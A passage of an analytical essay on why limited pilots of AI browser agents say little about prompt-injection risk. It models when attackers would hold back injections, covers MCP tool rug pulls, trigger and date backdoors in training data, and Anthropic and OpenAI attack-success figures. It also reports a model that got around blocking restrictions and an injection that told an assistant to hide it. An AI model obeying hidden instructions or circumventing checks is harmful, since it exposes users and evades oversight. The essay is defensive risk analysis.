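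An attacker who wants the files of one particular person in the pilot should usually strike immediately. The files are worth about the same before and after the general release, and the attacker needs to steal them only once, so waiting multiplies the expected gain by $wP$, which is less than 1. Waiting can be better if the target will soon have more valuable files. Suppose the person will be handling a merger by the time of the general release, and those files are worth three times as much as today's. With $P$ at 0.9 and $S$ at 0.3, the right-hand side is $0.95 \times 0.6 \times 3 = 1.71$ times the value of today's files, so the attacker should wait.

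A pilot without incidents is therefore somewhat better evidence about targeted attacks than about mass attacks, but only if it includes people someone wants to target.

### Better monitoring can make a pilot quieter

If a vendor gets better at spotting and fixing attacks during the pilot, $S$ falls. This widens the gap between $P$ and $S$ and gives attackers more reason to wait.

Suppose an injection would earn $100,000 in the pilot and $1 million after the general release, with $w$ at 0.95 and $P$ at 0.8. Under weak monitoring, $S$ is 0.75. Striking early then costs the attacker an expected $0.95 \times 0.05 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$47{,}500$ in later gains, which is less than the $100,000 from the pilot, so the attacker strikes early. If the vendor improves its monitoring and $S$ drops to 0.4, the expected loss rises to $380,000 and the attacker waits. The vendor sees attacks stop and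 may conclude that the agent has become safer, although it is as easy to hijack as before.

Better monitoring raises $p_{\text{notice}}$ but can lower $p_{\text{arrive}}$ in the formula for $d$, the chance that a vulnerable agent shows a visible failure. It is still worth having because it catches attackers who don't plan this carefully and, if it continues after the general release, cuts attacks short and reduces $B$. But monitoring only the pilot gives little protection in this example, reducing the attacker's expected total from $812,500 to $760,000.

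Attackers decide whether to hold back based on how stealthy they expect their attack to be. If they don't know that the vendor has improved its monitoring, they will strike as before, and the vendor is more likely to catch them.

### How long an unused attack lasts

Holding back makes sense only if the attack will still work later. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev had good reason to think that many attacks would. They cite evidence that only about 3–5% of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox over three years were independently rediscovered, which suggests that persistence, the chance that an unused attack will still work later, is close to 1. They also note that persistence falls as more people hunt for bugs, and that attackers should then strike sooner and at lower stakes.

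AI has greatly increased the amount of bug-hunting. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who runs the security company Margin Research, argues that this has created a new category of exploit. A zero-day exploits a secret flaw and becomes an "n-day" once the flaw is public. A "half-day" also exploits a secret flaw, but AI models examine the software so heavily that the exploit's owner has to assume someone else will find the flaw soon. d'Antoine concludes that owners should use half-days quickly.

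This essay is about a market and does not measure how long exploits last. It cites a steep rise in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities over the past year, but d'Antoine acknowledges that these do not correspond one-to-one with usable exploits. Discovering a flaw also does not stop an exploit from working until the flaw is patched. d'Antoine sees no clear way for defenders to automate patching fast enough to keep up, so a flaw could become widely known and stay open. Still, exploits are probably becoming shorter-lived, which weakens the argument that attackers will wait.

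A particular prompt injection may work for only weeks, because the vendor can update the model, another attacker can use a similar text and get it blocked, or the company's own red team can find it. The underlying weakness lasts much longer. New attackers kept beating KataGo after its developers had trained it against the old ones, and after known attacks on an agent had mostly failed, NIST's staff hijacked it 81% of the time with new ones.

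The mass attacker would not strike during the pilot just because the injection was unlikely to last. Even if it had only a 1% chance of lasting until the general release and no chance of surviving use, waiting would be worth an expected $95,000, compared with $1,000 for striking during the pilot. Short persistence matters more when the stages are closer in size. If an early-access programme had a million users and the general release ten million, an attacker whose injection could not survive use should strike early once $P$, the chance of the injection lasting until the general release, falls below about 0.105.

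Cheap replacement is a much stronger reason to strike early. Suppose an attacker who loses an injection can write another one for a cost $c$ that is less than $B$. Losing the injection then costs $c$ instead of the whole of $B$, and the condition for striking in the pilot becomes

$$A > w(P-S)\,c.$$

If a new injection costs $500 of effort, an attacker who could earn $1,000 by attacking during the pilot should always do so. Dziemian and colleagues' competition suggests that many injections are this replaceable, because participants showed no sign of running out of them.

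Attackers therefore have the most reason to hold back attacks that are hard to replace. EchoLeak, for example, combined an email that got past a classifier with a way to send data out through a trusted Microsoft service. A pilot is more likely to attract attacks that are easy to replace, which the vendor probably knows about already, than rare ones it could not have anticipated.

### Criminals, steady stakes and the cost of getting caught

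Many criminals would have no reason to wait, even with an attack they couldn't replace. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the stakes are roughly constant for someone who makes money from stolen credit cards. A card stolen this month is worth about as much as one stolen next month, so the best policy is to use the attack as early and for as long as possible.

A criminal who targets many products at once would not hold back for one vendor's pilot. A thief who plants instructions for any shopping agent, for example, is already earning money from agents on general release and would keep the scheme running, so the pilot's users encounter the attack as often as they encounter pages that contain it. But a criminal whose attack works only on the new product has more to gain after general release, when the number of potential victims jumps.

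In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that the original model defines stakes too vaguely to measure, and they think decision-makers in a political crisis will regard every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the model treats each period's stakes as independent of the last period's, although today's situation usually affects tomorrow's. The model also has no explicit term for losses, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been bugged.

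They replace stakes with a gain that can change over time, and add a loss if the target discovers the attack. When gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, they show that the attacker should either strike immediately or never strike. The reason is easiest to see when both are constant. Waiting $\tau$ periods then multiplies the attacker's expected payoff by $(wP)^\tau$, which shrinks a positive payoff and cannot make a negative one positive.

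Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that rise or fall at random. When each random step was small, the best time to strike was typically the last of ten periods. When the steps were ten times as large, it was usually near the start. This seems to conflict with Axelrod and Iliev's finding that attackers do better to wait when large stakes are rare. But the simulation picked the best moment on each path after the whole path was known. No attacker can do that, so the result is weak evidence about how a sensible attacker would behave.

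The criticism about time is the most relevant to a product release. The two-period version avoids it by making the stakes depend on the stage. The rule that an attacker should strike now or never does not apply here, because a release sharply increases the gains from an attack. A mass attacker therefore does best to wait until after the general release.

An attacker who strikes during both the pilot and the general release risks getting caught twice, which is another reason to skip the pilot. How much this matters depends on the attack. Someone who leaves an anonymous comment on a web page has little to lose, while a developer who publishes malicious software under their real name could lose their reputation or face prosecution.

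### The honeymoon after a software release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei et al., 2010) measured quiet periods after the release of ordinary software. It covered 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. For each release, it recorded the time until the first public disclosure of a vulnerability with a demonstrated exploit, and the time from that disclosure to the second.

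Clark and colleagues found that in 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait for the first vulnerability disclosure was longer than the gap between the first and the second. They call this a positive honeymoon. Engineers normally expect the opposite pattern, with bugs found fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. The median wait for the first disclosure was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. At least half of the releases would therefore have completed a 90-day pilot without a publicly disclosed vulnerability.

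In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability disclosed in a release also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unreported through at least one previous release. Familiarity with the code seemed to speed up discovery, since the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to that version as when it came from older code.

The effect is real but moderate. If disclosures arrived at random at a constant rate, the first interval would be the longer one about half the time, compared with the 62% observed. The share also varied from 49% to 71% between years. Many of the 700 releases are neighbouring versions of the same package with the same flaws, which makes them much less informative than 700 independent cases. The main figures also leave out releases that shipped with an already disclosed vulnerability. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median wait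 fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0.

The study is weak evidence that attackers wait on purpose. Clark and colleagues counted public disclosures, many of which come from researchers and vendors, so their count excludes flaws that attackers keep secret. Their explanations mostly concern learning. Finding the first flaw may teach people what to look for, or give them tools that make the second one easier to find. They also suggest that a first disclosure may attract other attackers. They left testing these explanations to later work.

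Under the learning explanation, unfamiliar tools and menus would lengthen a new AI agent's honeymoon. But if the vendor built the agent on a model that attackers already know from other products, they start with much of the knowledge they need, and some old attacks may work on the first day.

### Tools that turned malicious after people trusted them

The clearest cases of delay involve attackers who control software that other people install. They can publish a harmless version and change it later. Until then, researchers have no malicious code to find, so the attacker's opportunity is very likely to last, and the number of potential victims keeps growing.

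Agents are exposed to this through the tools they use. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a server that let AI assistants send email, had been secretly copying every message to its developer. The first 15 versions did only what the developer had promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field. Postmark, the email company that the package impersonated, also describes an attacker who built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor.

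The developer released the fifteen clean versions within two days at most. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reports that the package was first published on September 15 and had reached version 1.0.18 by September 17. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, and The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643. The case shows how easily a developer can create a reassuring version history, but it is poor evidence that attackers wait patiently.

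In a December 2025 report, Koi describes five Chrome and Edge extensions that behaved properly for years. The publisher uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019, and at least one earned Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels. In mid-2024, after more than 300,000 installations, an automatically installed update made all five check a server every hour for new code and run it with full access to the browser. The extensions also switched to harmless behaviour if someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect them.

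Koi attributes the extensions to a group it calls ShadyPanda, which had also tried faster schemes. In 2023 the group published 145 extensions that inserted tracking codes to collect commissions on users' purchases. In early 2024 it used other extensions to hijack web searches. The stores removed these extensions within weeks or months. The slower operation ran for more than a year after the malicious update, although it had started with far more trust and more users.

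It is less clear whether ShadyPanda planned this from the beginning. Koi presents the slow operation as a lesson the group learned from its faster ones, but three of the extensions were in the stores at least three years before the first fast campaign that Koi describes. The group may have bought the extensions, or decided only later to misuse them, though the result for users was the same. Koi sells software that monitors extensions after installation, so it has a commercial interest in this account. In Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), a Koi researcher blames stores that check extensions only at submission. A staged rollout has the same weakness if the vendor treats passing the pilot as permanent approval.

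A dormant malicious extension is hard to tell from one with unfinished code. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes an extension with permission to act on every website and an empty component. The researchers think an update was probably meant to activate it, but an ordinary developer could also leave an empty component behind.

An attacker who controls an MCP server can change an agent's behaviour without updating any software on the user's computer. The server sends the agent a written description of each tool, which the agent reads to decide how to use the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that instructions hidden in such a description could make the coding agent Cursor hand over a user's private keys while appearing to add two numbers. It also warned that a server can change the description after the user has approved the tool, which it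 calls a rug pull. It recommends that the user's software store a fingerprint of the approved description and use it to check for changes.

By August 2026, someone was trying a delayed attack on real projects. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. After three requests from a user, the server changed its descriptions to tell the agent to look for passwords and keys without letting the user know. One GitHub account proposed adding the server, or related files, to 23 projects within 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged the proposal when Fogel checked.

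A server that waits for three requests before attacking can pass a quick inspection, but real users would make that many on the first day of a pilot. The pilot would therefore trigger the attack, though someone would still have to notice it. A server that waited for 100,000 users would stay harmless throughout the pilot. Investigators don't report in any of these cases that the attacker was waiting for a vendor's pilot to end. But the ShadyPanda extensions turned malicious only after they had built up a large user base, and an attacker who follows the same rule will also hold back during most pilots.

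### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker can also build the delay into the model itself. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and then on smaller sets of examples. An attacker who poisons either can teach the model to behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then do something harmful. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have planted such triggers in research models. In some of the 2025 experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to install a simple trigger that made the model produce gibberish. Making an agent steal a particular file on cue is harder, so those experiments do not show that a few hundred would be enough for that.

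Ordinary users are extremely unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger. Suppose the trigger is three words drawn at random from a list of 50,000, which gives $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ phrases. The pilot of 4.5 million pages, at about 1,000 three-word sequences per page, contains 4.5 billion sequences. If these were random too, the chance of encountering the trigger would be about one in 28,000. The chance is even lower in real text, because unrelated words are less likely to appear together.

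A canary comparison would not help if both versions use the same poisoned model. Replacing the model may not help either, if the developer trains the new one on the same data. The attacker can therefore expect the poisoning to persist and can wait. Using the trigger phrase is riskier than waiting, because a vendor that finds the phrase in its records can block it and search for the documents that planted it.

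The trigger can be a date rather than a phrase that the attacker sends. Many agents receive the current date with each task, so an attacker could try to train a model to change its behaviour after a certain day. If that day falls after the general release, a pilot that uses real dates will not reveal the change, however many people take part.

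## How a pilot differs from the general release

An attacker can give a model a date trigger so that it behaves differently after a pilot than during it. Vendors also cause milder changes on purpose when they admit different customers, relax restrictions and replace parts of the agent between the pilot and the general release. A pilot's result applies to later use only to the extent that that use resembles what the pilot sampled.

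In the earlier notation, the failure rate in a pilot depends on $p$, how often each input arrives, and $f$, how often the agent fails on it. At general release, four things can change:

- the users, whose habits determine what the agent reads and whose accounts determine what a thief could take
- the permissions, meaning the sites the agent may visit and the actions it may take without asking
- the product itself, including its model, tools and safeguards
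- the hostile content, since attackers have more reason to write for a popular product

New users and new hostile content change $p$, and a new model changes $f$. Permissions affect both, because they determine which pages the agent can reach and whether an instruction it obeys can do damage.

Making the pilot bigger does not fix a mismatch. Suppose a share $u$ of later sessions is of a kind that the pilot excluded, such as sessions on banking sites, and everything else stays the same. After $n$ sessions without a hijack, the rule of three limits the hijack rate only for the kinds of session that the pilot included. The upper bound for the general release is

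$$F_{\text{release}} \le (1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u.$$

If $u$ is 5%, a clean pilot of 200,000 sessions gives a bound of 5.001%, and one a hundred times larger still gives just over 5%. This bound allows for every banking session ending in a hijack. Nobody would expect that many, but a lower figure requires a separate test or an assumption that banking sessions are like the others.

### The first thousand users of Claude in Chrome

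Anthropic released its browser agent in many stages and published test results along the way. Claude in Chrome, originally called Claude for Chrome, is an extension that reads web pages, clicks and fills in forms using the user's logins. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic released it to 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist for the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*.

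In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for "trusted testers" who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial services and from adult and pirated content. Claude had to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Anthropic also advised testers to start with sites they trusted and to keep Claude away from legal and medical information.

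These choices kept out many of the victims an attacker would most want. An accountant who can approve a company's payments, for example, is an obvious target and also has a sensitive setup. Even a long pilot with no thefts would be little evidence of how such a person would fare. It is less clear whether the testers met more or fewer attacks than later users. Enthusiasts may try odd tasks on obscure sites, which would raise their exposure, but following the advice about trusted sites would lower it.

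Anthropic already knew from its own tests that the agent was vulnerable. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new mitigations. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's email without checking. The mitigations stopped that attack and reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that a human can't see, the mitigations reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

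The independent software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", though he praised Anthropic's approach as the most open-eyed so far. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks, which matters because the product relies on users to confirm dangerous actions.

An agent with these test results could easily get through a small pilot without trouble. For 21 days, only the first 1,000 users had the extension. At the browsing and exposure rates of the earlier 4.5-million-page example, the whole group would have visited about eight injected pages, and about 0.1 pages with an instruction to run a damaging command or steal data. If Claude obeyed 11.2% of those instructions, the chance of at least one such hijack would be about 1%. The browsing figures are assumptions, and attacks by email would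 add to the risk, but they would have to add a great deal before three weeks without a hijack was much evidence that the agent was safe.

### Seven steps in a year

Anthropic widened access in several steps and changed the product at nearly every one. The 2025 rows below are based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who could use it | Some of what changed |
|---|---|---|
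| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue when the user switches tabs |
| September 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | New default model (Sonnet 4.5), work across several tabs |
| October 15 | The same group | New default model (Haiku 4.5), image uploads |
| November 24 | All Max subscribers, as a beta | Opus 4.5 as an option, scheduled tasks, new safeguards |
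| December 18 | All paid plans, as a beta | Links to the Claude desktop app and Claude Code, access to the browser's console |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | Automatic approval of actions |

The period from August 26 to December 18 lasted 114 days, but the longest stretch without a listed update was 40 days. A hijack rate measured over the whole period would therefore average several versions of the agent, and there would be the least data on the last version, which had the most users.

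Some of the additions also gave attackers new openings. Claude became able to read the console, a panel where developers see a page's error messages. A page's author can write any text to the console, so instructions hidden there could now reach Claude. Scheduled tasks can run when the user isn't watching, so anyone is less likely to notice a hijack. Another feature from November let a user approve a plan once and have Claude carry out the whole workflow without further questions.

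Other changes made the agent safer. When Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta in November 2025, it compared the August safeguards with new ones, using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The attacker's success rate against Sonnet 4 was 10.7% with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Against Opus 4.5, it fell from 7.6% to 1.4%. The old safeguards had hardly helped Opus 4.5, since the attacker's success rate was only 8.0% without any safeguards. September users therefore had much weaker defences than December users, and incidents in September might have made the December product look worse than it was.

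The table also shows that every paying subscriber had been eligible since December, so the general release in August 2026 did not bring in a new class of customer. The biggest change in users came eight months earlier, when the agent was labeled a beta. The general release mainly changed how much the agent could do without asking.

### Permissions at the general release

In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic announced that Claude could now act without the user approving each step. A classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which the user approves each action, the classifier does, or no approval is required. The classifier mode is the default in the new browser side panel, where users give Claude tasks.

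The pilot's confirmations and the new classifier are different filters on the same behaviour. Let $q$ be the probability that Claude, on meeting an attack, tries to do what the attacker wants. Let $a$ be the probability that the user approves the action, and $c$ the probability that the classifier lets it through. Then

$$\text{hijack rate with confirmations} = q \times a, \qquad \text{hijack rate with the classifier} = q \times c.$$

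Suppose $q$ is 10% and a careful tester approves one bad action in ten, so the pilot's hijack rate is 1%. The general release would have a rate of 0.1% if the classifier lets through one bad action in 100, but 5% if it lets through half. Counting hijacks in the pilot can't distinguish these cases because the pilot doesn't measure $c$. Counting the actions that users refused might help, since a refused action that an attacker had requested is direct evidence about $q$. But people also refuse actions that are ordinary mistakes by the agent, so someone would have to examine each refusal.

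Anthropic also relaxed one of the site restrictions. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* states that Claude now asks for permission before opening a financial site, whereas in the pilot it could not open one. Because the pilot included no sessions on these sites, it could not bound the failure rate there. Adult and pirated content remain off limits, and Anthropic still recommends against using Claude to manage financial accounts.

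Not every rule became looser. Claude needs explicit permission to delete email permanently, the kind of harm the "mailbox hygiene" attack caused. Anthropic's documents differ on purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them, while *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks first.

According to the same announcement, the side panel now runs a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, and the user's skills and connectors work there. Connectors link Claude to other services. In the pilot, an instruction hidden on a web page could make Claude misuse the sites it had access to in the browser. In the new version, it might also make Claude misuse the services the user has connected.

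### Test results for a moving product

Anthropic published new test results with the general release. An evaluation first developed around the time of the pilot no longer produced any successful attacks against the company's three then-newest models, even with the extra safeguards turned off. Anthropic retired it and instead reported results on stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. In the table, "probes" are detectors that scan what Claude reads for injections, and "action check" is the classifier that approves actions.

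| Published | Test | Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version, no mitigations | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | The same | Pilot version with mitigations | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker | Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | The retired evaluation | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, no probes or action check | 0% |
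| August 2026 | Stronger attacks | Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 17.6% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 with the probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks | Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with probes and action check | 0% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks | Fable 5 with probes and action check | 0.3% |

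The results for Opus 4.5 are the most useful for judging a pilot. With the best safeguards of November 2025, it failed against 1.4% of attacks in that month's test and 16.7% in the later one. Better attacks account for much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because Anthropic also changed how it graded results, let the model reason at length before acting, and ran the later test in Cowork. Still, anyone who took 1.4% as a lasting property of the agent would have been far too optimistic.

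Newer models resist the stronger attacks better, and the safeguards help a great deal. In July 2026, a month before the general release, Anthropic reported a similar browser test with 129 simulated environments and ten attempts in each. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 81 environments. With "auto mode", which combines the probes and the action check, 0.08% succeeded, all in one environment. Against Opus 5, 3.7% succeeded without safeguards and none with auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on, so it does not cover a user who chooses to skip all approvals.

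This is good evidence that the company had improved the agent, but almost none of it came from monitoring the pilot's first users for incidents. Anthropic first deployed the probes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and added the action check later, so the original 1,000 users tested neither.

If the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks the product will face, finding no hijacks in any of them would still only show that ten attempts are enough in fewer than about 2.3% of environments. But the testers chose the environments and wrote the attacks, so the sample was not random. The tests also cover only instructions hidden in web content. In July, Udinmwen (2026) reported another way to reach the agent in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*.

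The product kept changing after the general release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The new model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that the company reported. Those results are reassuring, but they came from rerunning the tests, and the pilot could not have provided them.

The model a user selects may not be the one that reads the page. If a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 describes a September 2026 test in which 29 browser attacks succeeded with the safeguards turned off, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. None succeeded with auto mode on. A filter meant for a different danger had changed how easily attackers could hijack the agent, and a vendor that tracked only the model's name could miss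 this.

### Hostile content for a popular product

Few people had a reason to write attacks for a browser extension with 1,000 users. An attacker who writes an injection for one particular agent has to study the agent, build the attack and test it. Let this work cost $C$. Let $r$ be the share of the agent's users who encounter the attack, $s$ its success rate and $v$ the attacker's gain from each hijack. The work pays for itself once the number of users exceeds

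$$N = \frac{C}{r\,s\,v}.$$

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, one user in 1,000 opens the planted page, half of those attempts succeed and each hijack earns $20. The attacker earns an average of one cent per user, so the attack is profitable only if the product has more than 500,000 users. In a pilot with 1,000 users, it would earn $10. If the vendor reduces the success rate to 5%, the attack becomes profitable only above five million users, so a more robust agent also attracts fewer attacks written specifically for it.

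As a product grows, more kinds of attack become worth writing, so the exposure rate rises along with the number of sessions. If sessions increase a hundredfold, the exposure rate increases tenfold, and the success rate stays the same, hijacks increase a thousandfold. A vendor that multiplied the pilot's hijack rate by the number of sessions in the general release would underestimate the total by a factor of ten.

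In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic notes that an attacker need not target a specific user, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Sending the email costs about the same whether one recipient in 10,000 uses the agent or one in ten, but the attacker can compromise far more agents in the second case.

The system card also has evidence that attacks work better on the model they were written for. Gray Swan, which runs the public hijacking competitions, builds a benchmark from the strongest entries. Models that were targets in those competitions usually do worse on it than models that weren't, because participants often tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the participants had not attacked, to make the comparison fairer. Attackers can, however, practise directly on a popular product.

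The attacker's effort can matter even more. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, an earlier version of this attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts, while a version trained for longer, on a wider range of attacks, succeeded on 90.93%. With the probes on, the rates were 0.39% and 18.21%.

These figures come from coding tests, where the agent has different tools from a browser agent. A filter also passed some of the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it later attacks. A real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's setup, and repeated attempts risk detection. The results show how much stronger attacks could become, but they are not evidence that criminals have written such attacks for Claude in Chrome.

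The vendor can also improve its defences after a pilot. Anthropic adds attacks that succeed against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. Because both hostile content and defences change, the hijack rate could rise or fall after the pilot, and the pilot's rate isn't enough to predict which.

### The reasons given for widening access

At the start of the pilot, Anthropic said it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and get their success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. In November 2025, it said that improved test results had informed its decision to open the beta to all Max subscribers, and added that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its defences gave it the confidence to make the product generally available, and cited the evaluations in the table as support.

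Anthropic's published case for each expansion of access rested mainly on red-team evaluations rather than on a lack of incidents in the pilot. Its general release announcement gives no count of attacks or hijacks among pilot users, so outsiders can't tell how much real use contributed to the decision.

Anthropic said it hoped the pilot would reveal new attack patterns in real use, which it could then teach its models and classifiers to recognise. Internal tests can't reproduce everything people ask an agent to do, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. A year later, Anthropic named real-world monitoring as one of three sources for its attack library, alongside its own automated attackers and external red-teamers, but did not say how many attacks came from each.

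The pilot needs to supply only examples of attacks if the company judges safety from tests in which every session contains an attack. This is sensible because a single attack found in real use can improve every later test, even if the pilot is far too small to estimate how often such attacks occur. The weakness is that the company chooses the tests and decides when the results are good enough.

### Operator and Atlas

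In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used its own browser to do tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. In *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI said it was "starting small" with Pro subscribers in the United States and planned to expand to the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator' AI for Performing Web Tasks* (2025) describes the purpose of the limited release as refining the technology with users' feedback.

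ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* quotes the condition for expansion as confidence in the agent's "safety and usability at scale". A limited release can show a good deal about usability, because every user who struggles with a form supplies evidence. Safety against attackers at scale is harder to assess from a small release, because many attackers are drawn by a large number of users.

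OpenAI limited access to the agent in its Atlas browser much less than Anthropic, which had begun its pilot two months earlier with a cap of 1,000 people. Atlas launched on October 21, 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). As OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* explains, the browser was open to Mac users worldwide, including those on the free plan, while its agent mode was a preview for the Plus, Pro and Business plans. Opening a preview to whole subscription plans puts more users at risk from the first day. Having more users also makes the preview more likely to attract attacks and produce evidence about them, if anyone can recognise the hijacks.

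OpenAI discontinued Atlas instead of developing the preview into a lasting finished browser. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it told customers that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, about nine and a half months after launch, and pointed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI then had to apply whatever it had learned about Atlas users to products with different permissions and possibly different users.

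One "preview" went to 1,000 people from a waitlist, and another went to every subscriber to several plans. Readers can learn little from the label about how hard anyone had tried to attack the agent.

### Restrictions that protect users

A defender of limited releases might say that it is unfair to blame companies for being careful. In August 2025, Anthropic had an agent that failed against about one in nine attacks in its tests. Giving that agent access to people's bank accounts to get a more representative sample would have been reckless. A pilot is meant to limit harm while the vendor learns.

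Anthropic probably lost little evidence about attackers by restricting the pilot. A pilot with 1,000 users would probably not have encountered a serious attack on a banking site even if the company had allowed such sites. Blocking them removed some of the worst possible losses while only slightly reducing $d$, which was already low. The restrictions also did not limit the red team, because Anthropic ran all its safety evaluations in the experimental autonomous mode, with fewer confirmations than ordinary testers had.

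The pilot's restrictions leave gaps in its data, which matter once the company lifts those restrictions. Claude still can't open adult sites, so the lack of pilot data about them matters little. But it can now open financial sites with permission and take many actions without asking. The experience of the first 1,000 users is close to irrelevant to these two changes, so evidence of their safety has to come from tests of the new permissions and from what happens after users get them.

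## What limited releases do catch

Releasing an agent in stages can limit harm, reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it, or expose a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Each benefit can come without the others. For example, a pilot with 1,000 users limits the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it, and finding an unexpected problem can improve the product even if it is too late to help the people in the pilot.

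### Learning what nobody thought to test

OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it assumes that AI will improve gradually, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing systems gradually also gives society time to adapt. On this view, a company that kept its agent in the laboratory until it passed every test would eventually release it to everyone at once, along with any problems the tests missed.

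Some of the best early evidence comes from GPT-3, a text-writing model that OpenAI began offering to developers through a private beta in June 2020. The company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and malware. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which had been less prominent in the company's risk assessments.

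OpenAI limited the length of its model's output as a safeguard, because past influence operations had relied on people writing long articles. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. Internal tests could hardly have shown this, because it depended on what real customers would try to do.

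The spammers were adversaries, so real use can expose some deliberate abuse. But a spammer needs an account and sends many requests through it, which gives the company a record of the abuse and someone to ban. A person who hides instructions in a web page needs no account, so the only customer in the company's records may be the victim.

By July 2026 OpenAI was making a similar argument about agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a restriction blocked the model, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, where earlier models would have given up. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed the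 earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

This is strong evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but no attacker was involved. Ordinary work provoked the behaviour, so more use produced more examples. In one case the model also wrote, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting around a security check. The attacker in EchoLeak, by contrast, told the assistant not to mention the email that had hijacked it.

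OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. A period without incidents is useful evidence about this kind of failure because staff keep giving the model the type of work that caused it before.

Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote its 2022 post, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that its newer statement tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This resembles Microsoft's "red button" rule, under which a release keeps spreading until someone finds a problem. The rule works tolerably well for medical spam, which the company can see in its own records, but badly for hidden instructions, which may never turn up in a small release.

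### Crashes and faulty updates

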